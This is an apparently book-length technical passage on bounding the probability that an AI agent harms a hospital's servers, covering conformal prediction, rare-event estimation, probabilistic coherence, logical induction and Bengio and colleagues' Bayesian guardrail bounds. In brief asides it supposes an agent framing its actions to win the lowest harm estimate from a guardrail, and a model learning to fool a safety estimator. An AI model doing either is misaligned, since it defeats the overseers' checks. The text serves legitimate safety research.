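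Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal g. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If the claim is that the rate is at most p, and testing has been clean, the worst prior puts 90% of its weight exactly at g and the other 10% just above p. Bayes' rule then gives

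> odds that the claim is true ≈ prior odds × e^((p − g)n).

Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its agent meets a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁸. The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes about 75 million harm-free actions. If its initial confidence is only 10%, it needs about 520 million. At 50%, it needs almost exactly the 300 million given by the rule of three.

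Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked through the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million for someone who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for someone who was 10% confident.

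No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal g, because the prior statement doesn't cover rates below g. Software updates also require more testing. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and the company installs new software. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million clean miles. If the company is 80% confident, the car needs about 170 million, far more than the first version needed. AI developers who replace their models every few months would need to do this additional testing each time.

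When records count a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, attempts to use them conservatively can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A guardrail log with a single column for "errors" would have the same defect.

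### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee about individual predictions without any model of the world. Suppose the hospital has a program that predicts how many patient records a command will change, and wants an upper limit that holds for at least 90% of commands. The common "split" version has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of n past commands that played no part in training the program, along with the number of records each one really changed.
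2. Give each command a score for how far the program fell short, here the actual number minus the predicted one.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate m, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − m), rounded up.
4. For a new command, add this score to the program's prediction. The sum is the upper limit.

With 99 past commands and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 40 and the program predicts 200 changed records for the next command, the limit is 240.

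If the old commands and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, the new command's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability at least 90% it is among the lowest 90, and the true number is then within the limit. This proof doesn't depend on how good the program is. A bad program produces large scores and therefore loose limits, but the limits still hold for 90% of commands.

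Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an AI agent. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) lists three ways to break it: selecting the calibration examples by hand, updating the system after calibration, and letting an adversary choose new cases after seeing the old ones. If only the mix of cases has changed, engineers can reweight the calibration scores, but they need to know how much more or less common each kind of case has become. An agent can also change the mix through its own choices.

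The position in step 3 must not exceed n, so the miss rate m cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples the minimum is 1%, and a miss rate of 10⁻⁸ requires almost 100 million examples. This is about a third of the number that the rule of three requires, because 10⁻⁸ here is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. For the set they actually have, the miss rate is above 10⁻⁸ with probability about 37%. Reducing this probability to 5% takes 300 million examples, as before.

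Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over commands, so the limit could be wrong for every one of the few commands that touch the backups. Having 90% coverage for each command would be much better, but Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that this is impossible in any useful sense without further assumptions.

The reason is that cases vary continuously in some respect, so no case recurs exactly. Any finite calibration set then almost certainly contains nothing from a small enough neighbourhood of the new case. The same data could therefore have come from a world where outcomes differ only inside that neighbourhood, and a method that works in every world has to allow for both possibilities. If the outcome is simply harm or no harm, the predicted set must contain "harm" at least 90% of the time and "no harm" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore contain both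 at least 80% of the time, and in those cases it rules out neither outcome.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires coverage within every group of cases above some minimum size. They found that essentially no method does better than the ordinary one run with a much stricter miss rate. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the overall miss rate has to be about 10% × 1% = 0.1%, which makes the limits far looser. Guarantees for a restricted collection of groups are feasible, as they are for multicalibration, but someone has to choose the groups in advance.

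### Certifying language models from outside

Mouzouni's paper (February 2026, revised that November) adapts conformal prediction to test AI systems using only query access. The tester asks the system each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. People or programs supply correct labels for the calibration questions, and each question's score is the rank of its first acceptable answer. A threshold computed from these scores determines how many top-ranked answers to include for a new question. A "reliability level" estimates how often the most frequent answer alone is acceptable.

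Mouzouni tested five models, all released in the first half of 2025, on up to five benchmarks. Reliability levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The 95% lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below these levels. The highest figure is somewhat suspect because GPT-4.1 itself judged which TruthfulQA answers were acceptable, without reference answers. In a separate comparison on other benchmarks with known answers, GPT-4.1 approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers it judged.

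Sometimes none of the ten samples is acceptable, so the procedure can add a flag that the right answer may be missing. The formal guarantee counts a flagged failure as a success. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-4.1's answer sets contained an acceptable answer for only 71% of the problems, against a target of 90%. Counting flagged failures as successes raised the figure to 96%. But the procedure flagged 72% of the problems, because in this setting it adds the flag whenever all ten samples agree, even if they are right. So although the guarantee is true, a user learns little from it about any particular answer.

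The largest calibration sets had 500 questions, too small to certify a miss rate below about 0.2%, which is 200,000 times the hospital's limit per action. The experiments also cover only single-turn answers. An agent on a server takes many actions in sequence, and each one changes the situation for the next. Extending the method to such interactions remains future work.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

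All these methods treat the system as a black box. By also looking inside it, developers may be able to estimate how often it would do something it has never done in any test. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For small transformer language models, they tried to estimate how often an input drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution makes a given token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. They considered cases where this happens too rarely to observe by ordinary sampling.

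One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target is more common, then corrects for this by weighting each hit by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the target appears once in 10⁸ ordinary inputs but once in ten altered ones. If the hits have an average weight of 10⁻⁷, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, and a few hundred samples may be enough. However, the search for a good altered distribution has to find inputs that trigger the target, and any kind of trigger it misses adds nothing to the estimate.

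The other approach extrapolates from activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the activations just before the output for ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. From 10,000 inputs it gets 100 million artificial activations, some of which may produce the target even if no real input did. This works only if the two parts are independent. The method first transforms the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

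In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, that comparison first adjusted the estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which is the worst possible error for a guardrail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros and tended to overestimate rare events.

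The same 2026 paper introduces a third method, which works in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage, so eight stages with a pass rate of one in ten give 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it erred on the high side. The new method generates its activations from a fitted distribution, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how good the fit is.

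ARC has meanwhile moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious theory. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that probability with about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

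ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimators that deduce a network's behavior from its structure. Roughly, every kind of network should have such an estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time, given a sufficiently short explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be as long as the network and need not make sense to a human. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks without useful structure would do much better on trained ones. ARC would then estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training, since a model could otherwise learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

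So far the results cover networks much simpler than a language model, and they are further still from predicting what a model's actions would do to a hospital's servers. In 2025 ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on networks with random weights. It tracks the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives theorems and experiments for wide networks of this type, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms. For trained networks, ARC has made partial progress on a two-layer case where only the second layer is trained.

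### Where the smaller numbers come from

If an agent takes a million actions in a year without causing harm, that record barely distinguishes a harm rate of 10⁻⁸ per action from one of 10⁻⁷. The record has probability 99% under the first rate and 90% under the second, so it shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.09. For a harm that requires a condition that has never occurred, such as the agent obtaining the password to the off-site backups, the record may not shift the odds at all, because two theories can make the same predictions about the test period and completely different ones about what happens afterwards.

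The hospital can still argue that the probability of harm is small if it knows how the harm would happen. Suppose it keeps two copies of its records, and an action destroys each copy with probability 10⁻⁴. About 30,000 trials per copy without a loss are enough to support a rate that low. If the losses are independent, the probability of losing both copies is 10⁻⁸.

The argument then depends mostly on failures being independent, and experience with software gives reason to doubt that they are. Engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Similarly, a single misunderstanding of a request to free up disk space might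 lead an agent to delete both copies.

To measure the dependence directly, the hospital would have to count how often both copies are lost, which takes the 300 million trials the argument was meant to avoid. It therefore needs a model of why copies get lost. It can check that model against losses common enough to observe, but has to trust it for a combination nobody has seen.

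## Logical consistency among probability estimates

A model of how the hospital might lose its records has to supply many probabilities: that a script has a fault, that the fault destroys one copy, that the second copy goes with the first. Engineers can combine these numbers only if they agree with one another under the laws of probability and logic. This property is logical consistency, also called coherence. Let H be the harm event and F a hidden fault in a script. Five constraints matter most for a guardrail:

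- Complement: P(not H) = 1 − P(H).
- Conjunction: P(F and H) = P(F) × P(H | F), which is never more than P(F) or P(H).
- Entailment: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Losing both copies implies losing the first, so it can't be more probable.
- Total probability: P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F) + P(not F) × P(H | not F).
- Bayes' rule: P(F | H) = P(F) × P(H | F) ÷ P(H).

The rules for consistent probabilities all follow from three axioms and the definition of conditional probability. The axioms are that no probability is negative, that logical truths have probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B when A and B cannot both be true.

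### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey these laws is about bets. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* examines, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

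1. Someone who believes a claim to degree q should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If a person's prices violate the laws of probability, a bettor can pick tickets at those prices that leave the person with a loss however the facts turn out. This is a theorem.
3. Prices that obey the laws never allow this. Lehman and Kemeny proved it independently in 1955, for finite sets of bets.
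4. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss that one could have avoided, so degrees of belief ought to obey the laws.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is 51% sure of a claim and 51% sure of its negation. This person would pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.02 to get $1 back and is certain to lose 2 cents.

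The first premise assumes that a person who would accept each bet separately would also accept them together, which step 2 requires. But someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets and refuse to take both. The tickets therefore have to pay in something whose value adds up across bets. The sure loss also depends on whether the person buys or sells. If the person in the example sold both tickets at the same prices, they would have a sure gain of 2 cents.

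The main objection is that the argument concerns betting, while its conclusion concerns belief. A person can decline to bet, and can believe something without being disposed to bet on it. Suppose someone knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. Being 50% sure of it seems reasonable, although she knows that 50 cents cannot be the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is true. David Christensen tried to save the argument by considering "simple agents" who value only money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even for these agents, the sure loss shows a defect in the combination of beliefs and preferences, and the beliefs alone might be fine.

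This objection seems much weaker when the estimates come from a guardrail. The hospital uses them to make decisions, so nobody needs to argue that they should guide action. An agent that wants its actions approved could play a role like the bookmaker's by presenting each action in whichever way gets the lowest estimate.

Another argument uses the Brier score instead of bets. The person with two beliefs of 51% gets a total penalty of 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever claim is true, while two beliefs of 50% would get 0.5. In general, for any inconsistent set of probabilities for a finite number of claims, some consistent set has a lower Brier penalty in every possible case. An inconsistent forecaster is therefore less accurate than it could be, though the difference may be tiny, as in this example.

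### One action, two answers

Suppose the hospital sets a guardrail to block any action with a harm probability above 1%, a much looser limit than before, and the agent proposes to run a new script. When the engineers ask the model behind the guardrail directly, it puts the probability of harm at 0.4%. They then ask in steps. The model gives a 5% chance that the script has a hidden fault, a 30% chance of harm if it does, and a 0.1% chance of harm if it doesn't. By the law of total probability,

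> P(H) = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01595, or about 1.6%.

The action passes by one route and fails by the other. Potash (2026) ran this kind of comparison on seven language models in *Latent Coherence*.

The answers conflict even if we ignore the small risk from sound scripts. Harm through a fault entails harm, so the probability of harm must be at least the 1.5% that the stepwise answers give for harm through a fault. The direct answer of 0.4% violates this. If the engineers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a fault given harm, the stepwise total gives 0.015 ÷ 0.01595, or 94%, but mixing in the direct answer gives 0.015 ÷ 0.004, or an impossible 375%.

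The hospital cannot derive a bound from this model because the model's estimates contradict each other. If the assumptions A behind a guarantee include that these estimates are correct, then A is false whatever the truth about the script.

Simple rules for combining the two answers don't solve the problem. Their average is 0.9975%, which narrowly lets the action through, but nothing about the script makes the average a better estimate than either answer. Taking the higher answer is more cautious. But the engineers could break the question down by operator, by server or by time of day, and each breakdown might give a higher answer. If they try enough of them, the guardrail may block almost everything. The maximum could still be too low, since every estimate may miss the same hazard.

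The engineers can find out which estimate has to change. To bring the total down to 0.4%, the chance of a fault would have to be about 1% instead of 5%, or the chance of harm given a fault about 6% instead of 30%. They can investigate both possibilities, for example by checking how many similar scripts turned out to be faulty.

### Consistent, calibrated or accurate

Suppose the model resolves the conflict by lowering its estimate of the chance of a fault to 1%. Both ways of calculating the risk now give 0.4%, and the estimates satisfy every constraint. If 5% of such scripts are faulty, the real risk is still 1.6%, but the guardrail now allows the script and there is no longer an inconsistency to warn of the error. Consistency depends only on how the estimates relate to one another, so a model's estimates can be consistent even if they reflect no information about scripts.

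Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency either. Take 10,000 actions, of which half touch the backups. Of these 5,000, 80 cause harm, and of the other 5,000, 10 do. A model answers two classes of question about each action:

| | "Will it cause harm?" | "Will it cause no harm?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the backups | 0.9% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Does not | 0.9% | 99.8% | 100.7% |

The answers to the first question are perfectly calibrated because 90 of the 10,000 actions cause harm. The answers to the second are also perfectly calibrated because 98.4% of the backup actions and 99.8% of the others are harmless. Yet the two answers contradict each other for every action. A guardrail with a 1% limit on the probability of harm would allow every action if it used the answers to the first question. If it used the answers to the second, it would block the backup actions and prevent 80 of the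 90 harms.

Inconsistency between estimates shows that at least one is inaccurate, even without any record of outcomes, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. In the script example, the answers differ by a factor of four, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of two or more. Agreement between the routes puts no similar limit on their error, since both can be wrong by the same amount.

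### Why full consistency is out of reach

Some contradictions appear only when three or more estimates are checked together. Suppose the hospital keeps three copies of its records and knows that a planned migration will destroy exactly one. The model gives the copies probabilities of 10%, 30% and 40% of being destroyed. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 80%. A check that compared only two estimates at a time would miss the error, because any two of them are compatible with what the hospital knows.

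*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studied the general problem, which Nils Nilsson had proposed. Given a list of clauses (basic statements or their negations, joined by "or") and a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether any probability distribution over the possible worlds gives every clause its stated probability. A possible world assigns true or false to each basic statement, so 50 statements produce 2⁵⁰ worlds, or about 10¹⁵. One can write the problem as a set of linear equations with one unknown weight per world.

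Deciding whether a list of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete. If the probabilities are consistent, there is a short proof, because a list of m probabilities that fits any distribution also fits one that gives nonzero probability to at most m + 1 worlds. But finding those worlds can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The problem is hard even for some kinds of clauses for which it is easy to decide whether they can all be true together (ordinary satisfiability). Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, found that deciding satisfiability is also NP-complete for a logic of statements about probabilities.

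These results describe the worst case, and solvers based on linear programming can handle many practical cases. A developer could also avoid contradictions by deriving every answer from one joint distribution, but a full table for 50 statements would have about 10¹⁵ entries. Computing even one exact probability from a more compact model is also NP-hard in general.

A second obstacle is that the entailment constraint applies to all implications, including those nobody has discovered. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the reasoner has to give it probability zero. Giving it 10% therefore breaks the laws of probability, even though that is the sensible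 estimate before doing the calculation.

The same applies to software. Once the hospital has the code of a script and the state of its servers, whether the script deletes the last copy of a file may be a purely logical question. A consistent reasoner with this information must answer 0% or 100%, but no algorithm can work out which for every program. The 5% chance of a hidden fault therefore partly reflects the fact that nobody has finished reading the code, and standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone who avoids inconsistency by refusing to have an opinion is any more rational than someone who weighs incomplete evidence about a logical truth.

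### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power. As in the Dutch book argument, bettors should not be able to exploit the reasoner's probabilities, but the standard considers only bettors whose computing power is also limited.

Every day, a slow deductive process adds some newly proved sentences to a list. The reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

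To see whether a trader is winning, one values its holdings in every world that the list has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is:

> No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A reasoner that priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof was on the list, gain 50 cents every day after risking only a limited sum.

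The continuity rule handles sentences such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If traders could react abruptly to price changes, no price for such a sentence would be stable. The rule requires orders to change gradually, so there is always some price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. Oakes used outcomes that similarly depend on the forecast to show that no prior is calibrated in every world.

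The main theorem is that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion for any deductive process. The algorithm gives each trader on a growing list a limited budget and pools their orders. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Every efficient trader eventually joins the pool, so none of them can exploit the market.

Several attractive properties follow from the criterion:

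- The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices are fully consistent. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- If an efficient program produces a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will take far longer than n days to appear.
- If the late digits of π really are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
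- Among sentences priced at around 80 cents, the fraction that are true approaches 80%, provided that it settles down at all.

The second property is the most useful for judging software, because a reasoner could learn that a certain kind of program never deletes a file long before anyone has proved it for each program.

But all of these results concern the limit. A price that approaches $1 eventually stays within any given tolerance of $1, but the theorems put no bound on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Such an inductor could therefore give every dangerous script a 0% chance of harm for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion.

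The missing deadline cannot be computed in general. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and tolerance, a day by which the price must be within that tolerance of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day on or after a deadline when the price is still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to less than $1, by another theorem, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so the deadline program cannot exist.

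A good bound may still exist for any one sentence, but the criterion doesn't provide it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of reasoning about logical facts.

### Measuring inconsistency and training it away

If full consistency is unattainable, a developer can still measure how inconsistent a model is and try to reduce it. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, does this with a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows carry probability estimates. An arrow from "fault" to "harm" holds the probability of harm with and without a fault. An arrow with no starting point holds an unconditional estimate. Several arrows may give conflicting estimates of the same variable, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Each arrow has a confidence β, which sets the penalty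 for departing from its estimate.

The inconsistency of the graph measures how badly the best single distribution μ fits all the arrows:

> inconsistency = minimum over μ of the sum, over all arrows, of β × D(μ ‖ p).

Here p is the estimate on the arrow, and D(μ ‖ p) is the relative entropy, the average of log(μ ÷ p) when outcomes follow μ. It is zero if μ agrees with p and grows as they differ more. For a conditional estimate, one averages it over the values of the condition. The inconsistency is zero exactly when a single distribution agrees with the estimate on every arrow that has positive confidence.

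The script example makes a graph with two variables and three arrows: the 5% for a fault, the pair of 30% and 0.1% for harm with and without a fault, and the direct 0.4%. Give each arrow a confidence of 1. The first two then amount to a single belief that harm has probability 1.6%, and Richardson's formula for two conflicting beliefs about one variable applies:

> −2 ln(√(0.004 × 0.016) + √(0.996 × 0.984)) ≈ 0.004.

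The best-fitting distribution is a compromise that changes every estimate:

| | Model's answer | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 5% | 4.3% |
| Harm if there is a fault | 30% | 17.6% |
| Harm if there is none | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harm, asked directly | 0.4% | 0.8% |

With a best fit of 0.8%, the script is under the 1% limit and the guardrail allows it. If the engineers trust the two stepwise arrows twice as much as the direct answer, the best fit becomes 1.01% and the guardrail blocks the script. The method quantifies the conflict, but whether the script is allowed depends on confidences that somebody has to choose and justify.

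A developer can use inconsistency as a training loss by adjusting the network so that its answers move towards the best fit, recomputing the fit, and repeating. Richardson shows that many standard losses are special cases of inconsistency. If a model gives an outcome probability p and the outcome happens, the inconsistency between the estimate and the observation is −log p, the ordinary log score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is, apart from a constant, the inconsistency between a predictor and a fully trusted dataset. With this loss, fitting data and removing contradictions are one task. Bengio and colleagues intend to train Scientist AI by removing inconsistencies of this kind.

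The data are essential because a model can also remove its contradictions by making every answer equally wrong, in this case by lowering the stepwise estimate to 0.4%.

Measuring the inconsistency of everything a model might answer is also infeasible. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) computes inconsistency by convex optimization, but in the worst case this is at least as hard as probabilistic satisfiability. In practice, a developer would check a sample of questions. Richardson proves that adding a belief never lowers the inconsistency, so the sample's inconsistency is only a lower bound on the total.

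The loss also gives little weight to conflicts between estimates of rare harms. For two small probabilities p and q with equal confidence, the formula above is about (√p − √q)². Estimates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ differ by a factor of 10,000 but add only about 0.0001 to the loss, while the fourfold conflict over the script adds 40 times as much. Training on this loss would mostly fix disagreements about common events and could leave very large ones around the hospital's original limit of 10⁻⁸. A developer could compare log-odds instead, which would make a fourfold conflict count about equally at 1% and at 10⁻⁸.

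## Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior over theories

Estimates that all come from one theory are consistent with one another, but the theory may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (released in 2024 and published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), Bengio and colleagues examine whether a guardrail can still bound the probability of harm under the true theory when that theory is unknown. Their bounds combine each theory's posterior weight with the probability of harm that theory assigns to the proposed action.

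The theories form a list, which may be infinite. The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. They hold wherever the harm probabilities come from, so these don't have to come from recorded harms. For the hospital's agent, a theory might predict which files a command will delete, while a separate specification, perhaps from a language model, gives the probability that losing those files counts as serious harm.

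The highest harm probability under any theory on the list would be a safe bound, as it is for the committee of wise people. But it would be nearly useless, because a list broad enough to include the true theory will usually also include one under which the proposed action is a disaster. The theorems therefore concern which theories a guardrail can safely ignore.

### Independent data

In the easiest case, the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, if no two theories on the list are identical, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 with probability one.

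Comparing the truth with a single rival shows why. Each observation changes the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's posterior to the rival's by log(P(observation | truth) ÷ P(observation | rival)). The average change is the relative entropy between the two, which is positive whenever they differ, so the ratio grows without limit. In the earlier cleanup script example, each clean run adds about 0.001 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the script is sound. The odds start at 99 to 1, so their logarithm rises from 4.6 to 5.6 after 1,000 clean runs. A single harm would lower it by 13.8.

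When there are infinitely many rival theories, showing that the true theory eventually outweighs each rival separately doesn't prove that the posterior converges on it. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It shows that if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it, except for a set of possible truths whose total prior weight is zero. If the theories can be listed, a true theory with positive prior weight cannot belong to that set, so the posterior converges on it. If the theories form a continuum, each one may have zero weight, and this argument fails.

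The guardrail then looks for the theory that maximises

> posterior weight × probability of harm.

The cautious theory is the one on the list with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Once the true theory has the largest posterior weight on the list, the cautious theory gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. This is because the cautious theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's by definition, and its posterior weight is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as large.

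This bound holds for every action once the true theory becomes and remains the most probable, but the theorem doesn't specify when that happens, and nobody can observe it. If the cleanup script is faulty, the fault theory becomes the most probable only after the first harm, which takes about 1,000 runs on average. The rule would block the script before then, because the fault theory already has the larger product, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

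Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, since its own actions affect what it observes next.

### When earlier events affect later ones

In the general case, a theory gives probabilities for whole sequences of observations, and each observation may depend on everything before it. The posterior of the true theory no longer has to approach 1, because another theory may make the same predictions from some point onwards, and later data cannot distinguish the two. But the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight, and this is enough for a bound.

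The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior, W = 1 ÷ P(truth | data). By Bayes' rule, each new observation changes it as follows:

> new W = old W × P(observation | data so far) ÷ P(observation | truth, data so far)

The numerator is the posterior predictive, an average over all theories. To find the fraction's average value, we weight each possible observation by its probability under the truth. That probability cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the posterior predictive probabilities, which is at most 1. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

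Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 20%, so its inverse, W, is 5. The true theory gives a 50% chance that tonight's backup finishes on time, and all the other theories give 90%. The posterior predictive is therefore 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. If the backup finishes on time, the true theory's posterior falls to 12.2% and W rises to 8.2. If it is late, the posterior rises to 55.6% and W falls to 1.8. Since the two outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, the expected value of W is still 5.

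Next comes an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, one could buy it, sell when it had done so, and expect a profit. But nobody can expect to profit from a price that does not rise on average. Applied to W, the inequality gives:

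> With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ × the prior of the truth.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had already used this result in a 2022 paper on imitation learning. The most useful word in the result is "never", because it means a single δ covers the agent's whole lifetime. A bound that could fail afresh at each of a million actions would need a separate allowance for each.

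A small example from Bengio and colleagues shows that the result cannot be improved in general. There are two theories, and the first observation is either 0 or 1. The true theory gives 1 a probability of δ, while the rival theory gives it a probability of 100%. Both make the same predictions about all later observations. If δ is 5% and the true theory's prior is 1%, there is a 5% chance that the first observation is 1, in which case the true theory's posterior falls to 0.0505%, almost exactly δ times its prior, and stays there permanently.

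A first harm bound follows almost immediately. As long as the truth keeps at least δ times its prior,

> P(H | truth) ≤ the largest value of (posterior × probability of harm) on the list ÷ (δ × prior of the truth).

The truth's entry on the right is at least P(H | truth), because its posterior is at least as large as the denominator. The maximum over all theories is therefore also at least P(H | truth). The bound is weak because the denominator is small. With a prior of 1% and a δ of 1%, the denominator is 10⁻⁴. If any theory's product is larger than that, the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the probability of harm.

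The stronger version uses only plausible theories. With theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Only the most probable theory qualifies when α is 1, and more qualify as α falls.

The running total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α passes. If α is less than δ × the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is among the plausible theories at all times. This gives the main theorem:

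If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions, the probability of harm H under the true theory is no higher than the highest probability of H under any of the plausible theories.

Once a theory passes the cutoff, its posterior weight no longer affects the bound, so a theory with 1% of the posterior can determine the bound just as one with 90% can.

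### Three theories about one script

Suppose three theories about a new script remain after the hospital has looked at its logs:

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script works | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It mishandles large files | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| It overwrites the backups | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

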